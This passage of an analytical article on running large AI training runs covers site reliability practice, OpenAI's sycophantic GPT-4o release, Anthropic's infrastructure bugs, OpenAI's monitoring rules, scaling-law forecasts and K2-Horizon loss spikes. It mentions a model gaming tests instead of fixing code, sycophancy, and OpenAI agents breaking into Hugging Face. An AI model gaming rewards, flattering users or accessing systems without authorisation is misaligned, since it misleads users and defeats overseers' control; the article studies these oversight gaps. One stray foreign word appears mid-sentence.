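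Google's remedy is to divide the cluster into learners, groups of chips that each have their own copy of the model and their own share of the data. Unlike Meta's groups, the learners don't combine their gradients at every step, so their weights can drift apart. To limit the drift, the system splits the weights into 24 fragments. At every step, the learners send one fragment to a central program called the syncer, so each fragment is sent once every 24 steps. The syncer can proceed with a reply from only one learner, but waits briefly for the others. It calculates how much each learner has changed the fragment since the last shared version, and combines these changes, giving more influence to learners that have processed more text. Then it sends the new version back to the learners.

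When a chip fails, only its learner stops. After a short stop, the learner continues with slightly outdated weights and catches up through the regular exchange. After a longer stop, it copies the current state from a healthy learner while the others continue training. With 16 learners, goodput on the simulated 2.4 million chips rises from 40% to 86%.

The evidence that this produces equally good models comes from much smaller runs. The team trained a model with 5 billion weights on 1 trillion tokens, using eight learners and as many failures as 1.2 million chips would have. It averaged 69.8 on a set of text benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for a conventionally trained model without failures. For 16 learners, the number used to get the 86% figure, the team trained a model with 2 billion weights. Under the failures expected for 2.4 million chips, that model scored 53.4, compared with 55.1 for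 conventional training. The team expects the loss of quality to shrink with larger models and more training text, but it має compared quality only for models with up to 9 billion weights.

Google's method also relaxes the standard for a correct recovery. A conventional restart should continue the same run, and engineers can check this against the old loss curve, which is why operations discipline works so well for conventional restarts. With decoupled learners, the final weights depend partly on which learners responded in time, so there is no single correct loss curve to return to. The team's system can record the order of events and use it to replay a run exactly. But to find out whether the failures harmed the model, the team has to compare benchmark scores, which would miss any change in behaviour that the benchmarks don't test.

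## What site reliability engineering measures, and what it misses

Restoring a training run after a failure is much like restoring a website, and some people have done both. Todd Underwood, who leads reliability at Anthropic, previously founded Google's reliability teams for machine learning and briefly led reliability for OpenAI's research platform, according to the notice for his talk *SRE for AI and AI for SRE*. His field, site reliability engineering (SRE), keeps large computer services running with measured targets, on-call staff, automation and reviews of failures. The concepts below come from the first edition of Google's *Site Reliability Engineering*, which is about ten years old. Google has since rewritten the book.

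### Targets, budgets and pagers

Reliability engineers choose a few quantities to measure, such as the share of requests that a service answers successfully, and set a target for each, called a service level objective (SLO). *Service Level Objectives*, a chapter of Google's book, gives the example of a search service that should take less than 100 milliseconds per request on average. Engineers compare the service's measured performance with the objective and step in if it falls short. Without an objective, they wouldn't know whether or when to act.

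Google doesn't aim for perfect reliability. As Google's *Embracing Risk* explains, people whose phones work 99% of the time can't tell a service that is 99.99% reliable from one that is 99.999% reliable, and each such improvement may cost a hundred times as much as the one before. Each service therefore has an error budget, the amount of failure that its objective allows. If the objective is to answer 99.999% of 10 billion queries in a quarter, the budget is 100,000 failures, and a fault that causes 20,000 failures uses 20% of it.

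Developers may release new versions as long as some of the error budget is left. Once it runs out, releases stop while engineers make the service more resilient. They first try each release on a small part of the workload, a practice called canarying, so that a bad one uses little of the budget.

Engineers take turns being on call, often with a second person as backup. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response times of 5 minutes for services that people use directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These times depend on the service's availability objective, since 99.99% availability allows only about 13 minutes of downtime per quarter. An alert should wake someone only if it signals a threat to an objective and the person can act on it. Google finds that an incident takes about six hours to handle, including follow-up, so it allows at most two per 12-hour shift.

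After a serious incident, the team writes a postmortem, a record of what happened, why, and how to keep it from happening again. Google's *Postmortem Culture* says it must be blameless, because people who fear punishment hide problems. Teams decide beforehand which events require a postmortem. These usually include any data loss and any monitoring failure, which generally means a person had to discover the problem manually.

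### The same practice in a training run

Most of this carries over to training.

| Practice | Online service | Training run |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Share of successful requests, time per answer | Share of time spent on productive steps, time per step |
| Error budget | Number of failures per quarter | Hours of lost training per run |
| Who gets the page | Engineers responsible for the service | Engineers responsible for the cluster and the training code |
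| Incident | Errors, slow answers, an outage | A crash, a hang, a slowdown, an invalid number, a jump in the loss |
| Gradual release | New version for a small share of requests | New code on a short test job or a replay of earlier steps |
| Postmortem | Causes of an outage, and fixes | Causes of lost training time, and fixes for the rest of the run |

Suppose Meta had set an objective of 90% productive time for the 1,296 hours of Llama 3's pretraining that it documented. The error budget would have been about 130 hours, or about 17 minutes for each of the 466 stops. That would just cover a ten-minute restart and a few minutes of repeated work, but not a slow response by the on-call engineer. If a slow response left 16,384 GPUs hung for half an hour, it would waste about 8,200 GPU-hours.

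Of the practices in site reliability engineering, gradual release is the least applicable to training runs. A website has many separate users, so engineers can give a new version to only 1% of them. In a conventional training run, a change affects the whole model at once. Engineers can replay earlier steps to confirm that new code produces the same numbers, but they can't use a replay to predict what the model will learn from a new reward or a new mixture of data.

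### The argument that SRE is blind to behaviour

In a training run, SRE monitors throughput, loss, errors and hangs. None of these would reveal a model that earns full marks by altering the tests instead of fixing the program. Its reward would rise while every chip worked and each step took the usual time. The run would meet all its reliability objectives and leave its error budget untouched, so Google's rule would allow staff to make further changes.

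An engineer who read some of the rollouts might well notice the cheating. But an alert on the reward alone would be little help, because the reward also rises when a model learns to do the task properly.

Google's own book limits the practice in much the same way. *Service Level Objectives* says that all systems should track whether they return the right answer, but that correctness is "usually not an SRE responsibility to meet", because it often depends on the data rather than the infrastructure. *Embracing Risk* acknowledges that service failures can cause harm and loss of trust, but because these are hard to measure, Google concentrates on unplanned downtime. This division of labour is sensible for a search engine if another team is responsible for the quality of the answers, and a training run likewise needs someone responsible for the model's behaviour.

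Error budgets also work best when failures are small and interchangeable. Google gives the example of a contacts application. If some profile pictures fail to load, engineers can fix the fault while the service keeps running, but if the application shows one user's private contacts to another, they should consider shutting it down. Similarly, an objective of 99.999% acceptable rollouts would have allowed about 1,000 bad ones among Beam's 100 million. This might be fine if the bad ones were garbled answers, but not if they were break-ins to other people's computers.

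Google's engineers have come to a similar conclusion about their own services. In an article for USENIX, a computing association, Falzone and Sloss write that some Google products now have losses that must never occur, which means an error budget of zero. They describe a 2021 incident involving a program that automatically reduces the computing quotas of services that don't use them fully. The program received a wrong usage figure for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the cut for several weeks so that somebody could intervene, but it never notified anyone. When the cut took effect, it caused a significant outage.

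During those weeks, the service was in what safety engineers call a hazard state, a condition that will lead to a loss if circumstances are bad enough. Its ordinary measurements were presumably fine. A model that has learned to cheat but has not yet had a chance to do damage is in a similar state.

The rewritten edition of Google's book, by Beyer, Jones and colleagues (2026), has a chapter on major outages in which no component fails. The chapter opens with a day in 2019 when people searching Google Maps for places in Japan mostly couldn't find them.

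### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward in reinforcement learning. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings probably made this worse, because they can favour agreeable answers.

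The model did well on OpenAI's test datasets. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. This test resembles a canary release, but it was poorly suited to detecting sycophancy because OpenAI counts thumbs-up ratings, among other things, in its A/B tests. The test therefore partly measured the same approval that the training had rewarded.

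Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI chose to rely on the numbers over their impressions. It had no launch test for sycophancy, although its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, explicitly discourages sycophancy.

OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday, three days after the rollout began, the problem was clear. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The operational response worked well because OpenAI had an earlier version to return to and did so quickly.

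This was a release rather than a training run, and OpenAI checked much more than throughput and errors, so the case supports a broader claim than the one about SRE. Even when a company tests behaviour, a serious change can reach users if nobody thought to test for it, or if the people who notice it have no authority to stop the launch.

### Anthropic's three bugs

In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models received worse answers than usual. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes this entirely to infrastructure.

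The first bug initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

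The second bug, a misconfiguration, occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions.

The third came from a repair. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and put in a workaround. In August 2025, its engineers fixed what they thought was the underlying cause and removed the workaround. The workaround had been hiding a separate compiler bug, which now began to affect answers. That bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were switched on.

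| Fault | Start | Withdrawal or first fix | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophancy | 24 April | About 29 April | 5 days |
| Claude: wrong servers | 5 August | 4 September | 30 days |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August | 2 September | 8 days |
| Claude: dropped tokens | 25 or 26 August | 4 September (Haiku 3.5), 12 September (Opus 3) | About 9 and 17 days |

These were operational faults with a known correct state. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of hardware and wants users to get answers of the same quality from all of them. But a simple count of successful requests would include poor answers. The problem was a missing measurement rather than a lax objective. If the misrouted requests had counted as failures, even the initial 0.8% would have been eight times the error budget of a service with a 99.9% objective.

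Anthropic also ran benchmarks and safety evaluations and released changes to small canary groups first, but these checks missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the normal variation in feedback and did not open an investigation until late that month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately connect the increase with that day's change in traffic.

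The behavioural fault in OpenAI's update took three days to identify, while the first of Anthropic's infrastructure bugs went on for weeks. This is probably because the update reached OpenAI's users within two days, whereas Anthropic's bugs affected small and shifting groups. How quickly people notice a fault seems to depend more on how many of them it affects, and how consistently, than on whether its cause is operational.

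In both cases the companies relied heavily on users to tell them that something was wrong. A model in training has no users, and its cheating may show up only in rollouts that nobody reads.

### Paging staff about behaviour

A defender of SRE can reply that engineers can measure behaviour too. The definition of an objective doesn't restrict it to speed and errors, and both companies extended their checks after these failures. Anthropic added tests for unexpected characters and said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its live systems. OpenAI began adding sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even if testers' impressions are the only evidence.

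In August 2026 OpenAI applied the structure of on-call work to training itself, after its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face and early evidence had suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might have critical cyber capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and all evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as the company's Sol. For Astra, it also requires monitoring of all other use of the model with tools. The monitoring system checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

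OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system detects concerning activity. If the system identifies a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have 30 minutes to prove that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used for the model activity it covers.

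The pager and the half-hour response are familiar from SRE, but an error budget lets releases continue until failures use up the budget, whereas OpenAI's rule requires the activity to stop unless staff can show that nothing has gone wrong. Because the rule sets a stopping condition in advance, it belongs at least partly to experimental discipline. It is less strict than Fermi's safety rod, which dropped without anyone having to decide.

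It is also fairly slow compared with the work it covers. A reinforcement-learning run at Beam's pace would make about 150,000 more attempts in the hour that the two periods allow, and that hour starts only once the system has detected the activity.

False alarms could overwhelm the staff, too. Google's limit of two incidents per 12-hour shift allows 112 in a four-week run. If that run had 100 million rollouts, staff could handle only about one alert per 900,000 rollouts. OpenAI's announcement gives no figures for how often its alerts occur or how often they are false.

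Even if the alerts work perfectly, someone has to define beforehand what should trigger them. OpenAI's four categories mostly concern security breaches, which have fairly clear boundaries. A model that learned to flatter its graders would probably not trigger an alert. Cheating a grader might, if it counts as defeating a safeguard, but OpenAI deals with reward hacking mainly by changing the training.

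The USENIX article quotes four conditions for controlling a process, which the safety researcher Nancy Leveson took from the cybernetics pioneer W. R. Ashby. The controller needs a goal, a means of affecting the process, a model of it, and a way to observe its state. Staff can affect a training run by pausing it or returning to a checkpoint, and they can observe whatever they have chosen to record. For an ability that nobody anticipated, though, they have neither a specific goal nor a model of how it might develop, and faster paging doesn't provide either.

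SRE fills such gaps mainly through postmortems. Both companies' failures would meet Google's criterion of a monitoring failure, and both led to new tests. But such tests are added only after the first incident, which is tolerable for flattery or stray Thai characters but not for losses that must never occur. For this reason, Google now also uses a method of Leveson's to identify unsafe states in advance. Falzone and Sloss report that it has revealed hundreds of possible failures, and that each analysis takes a few engineer-weeks.

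The method suits a program that adjusts quotas, because engineers know what the program should do and can work through how it might deviate from that. They could also apply it to a training run's network access, tools and stopping rules, but less thoroughly to the model, because nobody can list its abilities in advance.

OpenAI's expert testers sensed a problem before release, though no test defined it. They could because they spent a lot of time with a finished candidate model. To get a similar warning during a training run, a developer would have to choose checkpoints and give people time to work with them, even when every measurement looks normal.

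## What can be predicted before a run, and what cannot

Before paying for a training run, developers try to forecast its results. Their forecasts of the final loss have been very accurate. Their forecasts of the model's score on a known test vary in accuracy, and some are close to useless, depending mainly on whether the small models used for the forecast can do any of the test. Developers can't forecast a score for a dangerous ability or tendency that nobody has a test for.

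### Forecasting the loss

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that gives the loss of a larger one. A common form is

L(C) = a·C^(−b) + L0

where

- C is the computation used for training, counted in FLOPs (floating-point operations, such as single additions and multiplications),
- L0 is the loss that would remain however much computation the developer used, because text is partly unpredictable,
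- a and b are constants that set the size of the remaining loss and how quickly it shrinks.

Developers train a series of small models with the same recipe, fit a, b and L0 to the final losses, and then plug in the computation planned for the large run to predict its loss.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that three small runs with 10^19, 10^20 and 10^21 FLOPs end at losses of 3.20, 2.80 and 2.50. The first tenfold increase in computation lowered the loss by 0.40 and the second by 0.30, which is three-quarters as much. If each further tenfold increase lowers the loss by three-quarters as much as the one before, the loss will be about 2.28 at 10^22 FLOPs and 2.11 at 10^23. In the formula, this corresponds to L0 = 1.60 and b ≈ 0.125, with a = 1.60 if C is measured in units of 10^19 FLOPs. If the third run had ended at 2.51, the forecast for 10^23 FLOPs would be 2.15, so a difference of 0.01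 in one small run would shift the forecast by 0.04. More small runs make the fit less sensitive to any one of them.

A good fit to the small runs is weak evidence that the formula will hold for larger ones, so developers check it on larger runs that they left out of the fit. *Delphi Midtraining Interactive Scaling*, a page of interactive charts, fits the formula to runs of up to 3 × 10^20 FLOPs and compares its predictions with the results of runs of 10^21 and 10^22 FLOPs. It fits separate constants for each combination of data mixture and learning rate; a law fitted to one recipe may fail for another. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveys earlier work on scaling laws and discusses why papers reached different conclusions. The choice of equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change the result.

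In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had forecast GPT-4's final loss from runs that used at most a ten-thousandth of the computation, but it published the forecast only after the run. The developers of Delphi, a family of open models from the Marin project, registered their forecast before the run, so they could not have chosen the formula to suit the result. The forecast used 1/300 of the computation of the largest Delphi run and came within 0.2% of its final loss, according to *About Delphi*, a page by the hosting company FriendliAI.

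Developers can also predict the shape of the whole loss curve. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) reports that the curves of models of different sizes become nearly identical after simple rescaling. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025), from the chip company Cerebras Systems, finds the same in families of language models if developers choose settings such as the learning rate and batch size to suit the amount of data.

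The Institute of Foundation Models compared the loss curves of four K2-Horizon models with between 3.7 and 36 billion weights, each trained on 22 trillion tokens. It divided each model's loss by that model's median loss over the last 1% of steps. The resulting curves are nearly the same, even though the largest model uses only about 4.7 billion of its weights at a time. The division by itself would make the curves meet only at the end.

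A shared curve is useful in operations because it gives engineers a known correct state for every point in the run. Cerebras used departures from the curve to find numerical faults in large runs. But the division removes the level of the loss, so the matching K2-Horizon curves don't show whether anyone could have predicted each final loss.

### Whether abilities appear abruptly

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, and an ability may depend on only a tiny part of that text. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that small models score at about the level of chance, with no upward trend, and scores begin to rise only above a certain model size. If that is right, small runs cannot be used to predict these abilities.

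Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the way researchers score a task can create the jump. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, each right or wrong independently of the others, and counts only if all ten are right. If accuracy per token rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90% as models get larger, the chance of a fully correct answer goes from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%.

This explains some jumps, but they can still be harmful. In a ten-step break-in, nine correct steps may achieve nothing, so the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. A smoother measure helps only if developers have thought to track it and know how it relates to success. Changing the measure also doesn't remove every jump. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) cites later work in which some breakthroughs stayed "stubbornly emergent".

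Other researchers link jumps in ability to the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) describes their view that an ability appears once the loss falls below some threshold. If so, a developer who can forecast the loss and knows the threshold could forecast when the ability will appear. But developers normally need a model that has already crossed the threshold to find it, so this method is little help in predicting an ability that no model has yet shown.

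### How often test scores can be forecast

Both positions can be right about different tasks, so it matters how common each case is. Lourie and colleagues re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study. Scores improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell on only 18 of them, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped, fluctuated a lot or showed no trend.

The choice of data also affected the result. For CoQA, a test of conversational question answering, one training dataset looked better than another when researchers measured the loss on web text, but worse when they measured it on computer code. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, scores rose and fell irregularly in one study but followed a clean trend in another.

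Krajewski and colleagues, a team at Apple, are much more optimistic. They ran 130 training experiments with models of up to 17 billion weights and skipped the loss entirely, relating the score Q on each test directly to the computation:

−log Q = A / C^α

A and α are constants fitted separately for each test. On multiple-choice tests, the team first adjusted Q so that random guessing scores zero. The team fitted the formula to runs of up to 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, then forecast the scores of larger runs on twelve tests. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

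The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lourie and colleagues counted a task as predictable only if its scores closely followed a simple function of the loss, and they treated S-shaped curves as irregular, whereas the Apple formula can describe them. More importantly, the Apple team fitted its formula only to runs that scored at least 5 points above chance, and its forecasts extended to at most 6.7 times the computation used in the fit. The result is good evidence that developers can forecast an ability that small models already have to some degree, but it provides little evidence about abilities that small models lack.

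Some methods improve on this by using more information. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trains a neural network on public checkpoints to continue a model's record of scores and losses. Its average error on 66 tasks is 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a conventional curve. But it needs scores the model has already achieved, so it is better suited to updating a forecast during a run than to making one beforehand. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) notes that most methods need either a family of models of different sizes or scores well above zero, and that a developer testing a new architecture may have neither.

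### Giving small models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, tackle the case in which small models score almost zero. They make a test easier by degrees until even the small models get some answers right. One method shows the model the first part of a worked solution. Another shows the whole solution with some of the words hidden. In a third, a stronger model that has seen the solution influences the choice of each token. The researchers then fit a single formula to the score as a function of both the computation C and the amount of help H:

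Q(C, H) = max(F, B + (A − B)·σ(β1·log C + β2·H + β3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

F is the score of a model that has not yet begun to improve, and A is the highest score the formula allows. B sets the lower end of the S-shaped curve, and the β's are constants. Because the formula adds C and H in the same sum, more help has the same effect as more computation, in a fixed ratio. Small models with help therefore provide evidence about larger models without it. To forecast the score on the original test, the researchers set H to zero and C to the computation used in the large run.

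In a test on Delphi and GSM8K, a model trained with 10^23 FLOPs scored 25.9%. The formula, fitted to models trained with at most 10^20 FLOPs, predicted that score to within 3 points. A conventional scaling law fitted to the same small models predicted a score 13 points too low. Adding models trained with up to 10^22 FLOPs barely helped, because most of them still scored close to zero.

Across Delphi and several families of finished models, hints cut the median forecast error from 21 points to 4.3. The tests were GSM8K, the mathematics competition AIME and the expert-level Humanity's Last Exam. One conventional forecast, based on two small Qwen2.5 models, was near 100% for a larger model that scored 12%. The forecast with hints was off by 3 points.

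Some caution is needed because Delphi was the only one of the five families built as a series for studying scale. On Delphi, the accuracy of the predictions also depended on training several copies of each small model, since runs with the same settings can turn out differently. With only the original copies, the average error rose from 3.3 to 10.2 points.

### A decision based on forecasts

The Institute of Foundation Models used forecasts to choose K2-Horizon's pretraining data. It compared three mixtures, one weighted towards web text, one towards mathematics, and one towards instruction-style data. For each, it trained 33 small models with between 36 million and 1.5 billion weights, and fitted scaling laws to their losses on several kinds of text. It then used earlier experiments with models of up to 7 billion weights to work out how such losses translate into scores on 13 benchmarks.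 It combined the two steps to forecast benchmark scores for models with up to 31.2 billion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens.

The forecasts reversed the ranking. In actual runs with 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture scored 40.5 on average and the web-heavy one 36.6. At 31.2 billion weights, the forecasts were 55.1 for the instruction-heavy mixture and 57.4 for the web-heavy one. According to the institute, instruction-style data helps small models quickly but soon stops adding much, while web text helps more as models grow. The institute chose the web-heavy mixture.

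*Signal and Noise* (2025) uses the term decision accuracy for how often small models rank datasets in the same order as large ones. If the institute's forecast was right, copying the ranking of its small models would have led to the wrong decision. But the evidence for the forecast is indirect, because the institute's account of the decision doesn't compare the forecasts with scores achieved at full size. Its published scores for the 32-billion-parameter model don't confirm or refute the forecast, since they were measured after mid-training and the final mixture differed slightly from the one in the forecast. To confirm that the ranking reverses at full size, someone would also have to train a large model on a rejected mixture.

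The predicted gap of 2.3 points is also about as large as the Apple team's average error, and the institute extrapolated much further.

| Forecast | Computation beyond the fit | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi's final loss (FriendliAI) | 300 times | 0.2% of the loss |
| Scores on twelve tests (Krajewski and colleagues) | Up to 6.7 times | 2.0 points on average |
| Delphi's GSM8K score, no hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | 13 points |
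| Delphi's GSM8K score, with hints (van Adrichem and colleagues) | 1,000 times | Up to 3 points |
| Average score for K2-Horizon's data mixtures (Institute of Foundation Models) | Roughly 7,000 times | Not given with the forecast |

The K2-Horizon distance is an approximate figure, the product of a twentyfold increase in model size and a 340-fold increase in tokens. The ranking may still be more reliable than the individual scores, because errors that affect all three mixtures equally cancel out. The choice of mixture mattered little in any case, and the institute says it gained more from new and varied data than from tuning it.

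Even a perfect forecast of the loss would not have been enough to predict K2-Horizon's scores at every point. During the first stage of mid-training, the 3.7-billion-parameter model's score dropped by about 28 points on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and by about 15 on GSM8K, without a spike in the loss. By the next checkpoint the institute tested, both scores were higher than before the drop.

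### Abilities and tendencies without a test

Some dangerous abilities do have tests, and developers could try to forecast those scores too. Van Adrichem and colleagues give such forecasts as one purpose of their research, but they have not tried hints on safety tests. Their method needs a correct worked solution to each problem. For tasks with many steps, they suggest replaying part of a successful attempt and letting the model finish it. Hints might also save money by reducing the number of attempts needed. On two sets of models with nearly equal scores close to zero, one attempt per problem with hints ranked the models about as well as five attempts without hints. The team estimates that one attempt by a frontier model at the UK AI Security Institute's cyber-attack exercise costs $3,000 to $5,000.

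None of this helps predict an ability or tendency that nobody has thought of. In one harmless example, K2-Horizon learned to look for code in a folder named /workspace, because the code was always there in one large set of the agent records used for mid-training. When evaluations put the code elsewhere, the model kept searching for /workspace. On tasks that did not name the right folder, it used twice as many commands and its success rate fell by 40%. A scaling law fitted to the loss on those records would not have revealed the problem, since expecting /workspace helps predict them. The institute found it because some of its evaluations happened to use a different folder.

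One could object that training is more predictable than this suggests. General capability tends to improve smoothly, and some researchers use benchmark scores to place many public models on a single scale of capability. On this view, a developer who uses somewhat more computation than last time will get a somewhat better model, and can prepare for it by studying the current one.

If dangerous abilities tend to rise with general capability, a developer can at least use a forecast of general capability to estimate roughly how much caution is needed. The forecast also makes a huge surprise less likely when the training recipe stays the same.

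But averages are smooth partly because surprises on individual tasks cancel out or are too small to show. OpenAI also forecast GPT-4's results on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. Krajewski and colleagues note that OpenAI found performance on individual problems could get worse with scale even while the average improved smoothly. On a test with 1,000 tasks, learning to do one more raises the score by 0.1 points, a twentieth of the Apple team's average error. An excellent forecast of the score can therefore miss a dangerous new ability.

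A smooth trend in ability also doesn't show how a model will use that ability. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* similarly argues that even successful extrapolations don't clearly translate into predictions of behaviour. Reinforcement learning is also less predictable than pretraining. Reflection AI reports that Beam's abilities improved with more reinforcement learning computation and showed no sign of levelling off, so planners can't use that run to estimate where the gains would stop.

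Forecasts therefore reduce the uncertainty of a run but do not make it routine. They are most useful for safety if developers write them down before training, as Marin did for Delphi's loss, and include forecasts for tests of dangerous abilities. If a model then scored 26% on such a test when the forecast was 13%, staff would have a clear reason to stop and investigate, even if the loss exactly matched its forecast.

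## Changing a run while it is under way

A forecast applies to the recipe developers had when they made the forecast, but they often change the recipe during the run. Some changes only stabilize the run or speed it up. Others alter what the model learns, and after enough of these it is hard to tell how much of the finished model the developers planned.

### What developers change

| Change | How staff make it | How they judge the result |
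|---|---|---|
| Skipping data | Leave out the batches around a spike in the loss, or return them later | The loss gets past the point of the spike |
| Lowering the learning rate | Shrink the steps, for a moment or for the rest of the run | The loss is stable and keeps falling |
| Rolling back | Load an earlier checkpoint and discard the training since then | The loss gets past the point of trouble |
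| Changing the data mix | Give some kinds of text a larger share | Test scores, because losses on different mixtures aren't comparable |
| Replacing code | Restart with the new version, or swap it into the running job | The numbers match the old ones, if only the speed should change |
| Changing the reward | Edit the grader or the scoring rule in reinforcement learning | The model's behaviour and its test scores |

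Meta's engineers made several changes to OPT-175B during training. When the loss diverged (kept rising instead of recovering), they lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint. They also tried a simpler optimizer, saw progress stall, and switched back.

Google's developers skipped data instead when they trained PaLM, a 540-billion-weight model described in 2022. Its loss spiked about 20 times. Each time, they restarted from about 100 steps before the spike and skipped 200 to 500 batches, and the spike did not return. To test whether the skipped text had caused the spikes, they trained on it again from a different checkpoint. The loss stayed normal, so the spikes must have come from a combination of particular data and a particular state of the model.

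Meta also changed Llama 3's training data during the run to steer what the model learned. It raised the share of non-English text and mathematics, cut back text that had turned out to be poor, and added recent web pages late in the run so that the model would know about more recent events.

### Spikes and rollbacks in K2-Horizon

To find spikes, the Institute of Foundation Models measures how abnormal the loss is at each step with

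z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 · MAD)

where m is the median loss over a trailing window of 1% of the run, and MAD is the median distance of the losses in that window from the running median. The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation. A spike begins when z exceeds 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps. In one example, a loss of 1.07 against a baseline of 0.89 gave a z of about 15. A typical fluctuation was therefore about 0.012, and a rise of 0.06 would have counted as a spike.

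Many spikes on this definition needed no response. Half of those in the flagship's first phase lasted four steps or fewer, too short to trigger the monitoring program, which acts only after ten high losses in a row. When a spike did need a response, the standard one was to restart from the latest checkpoint, at most 250 steps back. The run went back further 40 times, 29 in phase 1 and 11 in phase 2. The institute calls these rollbacks, and 35 of them followed a spike. The largest discarded 4,217 steps, or about 140 billion tokens, just under 1% of the run.

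In one rollback, an engineer presumably overrode the automatic rule. At step 84,114 of phase 1, the loss began to climb from about 0.9 to 5.4, and it stayed above 2 for 151 steps. The rule would have returned the run to step 84,000, but the run went back to about step 82,000. The loss did not spike when the run repeated the same steps.

The worst stretch began near step 199,555, where the loss jumped from about 0.9 to about 18. The run resumed from step 199,500 and spiked again in nearly the same place. Of the six attempts that reached step 199,538, five spiked there or within four steps. After a rollback to step 196,000, the replay got past this point, but new spikes followed near steps 199,860 and 199,900, and then near 200,520. The run resumed from step 200,500 more than forty times, and got past the last spike only after a rollback to step 200,000.

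The monitoring program checks the loss every 30 minutes, so forty automatic resumes would take about 20 hours. The institute deliberately set no limit on how many times the program can resume from the same checkpoint, because an engineer who sees repeated failures at one step can infer that the checkpoint itself may be at fault and decide how far back to go. Blind retries can also succeed, since one attempt in six had got past step 199,538. Still, a limit of five or so would have alerted an engineer just as well and saved much of that time.

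The same count for all six models shows how much trouble a finished model's own history can leave out.

| Run | Steps | Spikes on the path to the final model | Spikes on discarded branches | Rollbacks | Deepest rollback (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9B | 600,000 | 65 | 2 | 3 | 6,005 |
| 3.7B | 1,100,000 | 225 | 1 | 1 | 453 |
| 7B | 1,100,000 | 403 | 106 | 43 | 22,124 |
| 32B | 1,100,000 | 100 | 5 | 13 | 2,747 |
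| 36B (sparse) | 1,100,000 | 30 | 3 | 5 | 2,072 |
| 375B, phase 1 | 210,000 | 83 | 184 | 29 | 4,217 |
| 375B, phase 2 | 240,000 | 71 | 38 | 11 | 3,761 |

For the flagship, 222 of 376 spikes (59%) happened on branches the institute later discarded, so the run looks much calmer than it was if you follow only the path to the final model. But the total counts repeated attempts at the same few steps separately, so the stretch around step 200,000, which was in phase 1 judging by its loss level, may account for a good part of the 184.

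The table also supports Google's finding about PaLM. The 7B and 32B models trained on the same batches at every step, but the 7B model needed 43 rollbacks and the 32B model needed 13, so bad text alone can't explain the difference.

The learning rate schedule, chosen before the run, may have increased the number of decisions needed during it. The institute kept the learning rate at its peak throughout pretraining for every model except the smallest, and suspects this is why spikes continued until late in those runs. In the smallest model, whose learning rate declined, 91% of spikes fell in the first 40% of the run, compared with 52% for the 32B model. The flagship needed only three rollbacks during mid-training, when its learning rate was lower.

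The staff could do little to prevent individual spikes. The size of the gradient, an obvious warning sign, helped predict a spike only in the last ten steps before it, and by then the gradient's rise may already have been part of the spike.

### Acting on the width of a spike

The 3.7B model had 225 spikes and only one rollback, so most spikes can be left alone. *K2-V2* (2025), the institute's report on an earlier model with 70 billion weights, explains how the team decides which ones. A narrow spike usually corrects itself, however high it is, and a restart uses computing time. A wide spike suggests that training is diverging, and the team had seen wide spikes sometimes harm the model's performance on tasks.

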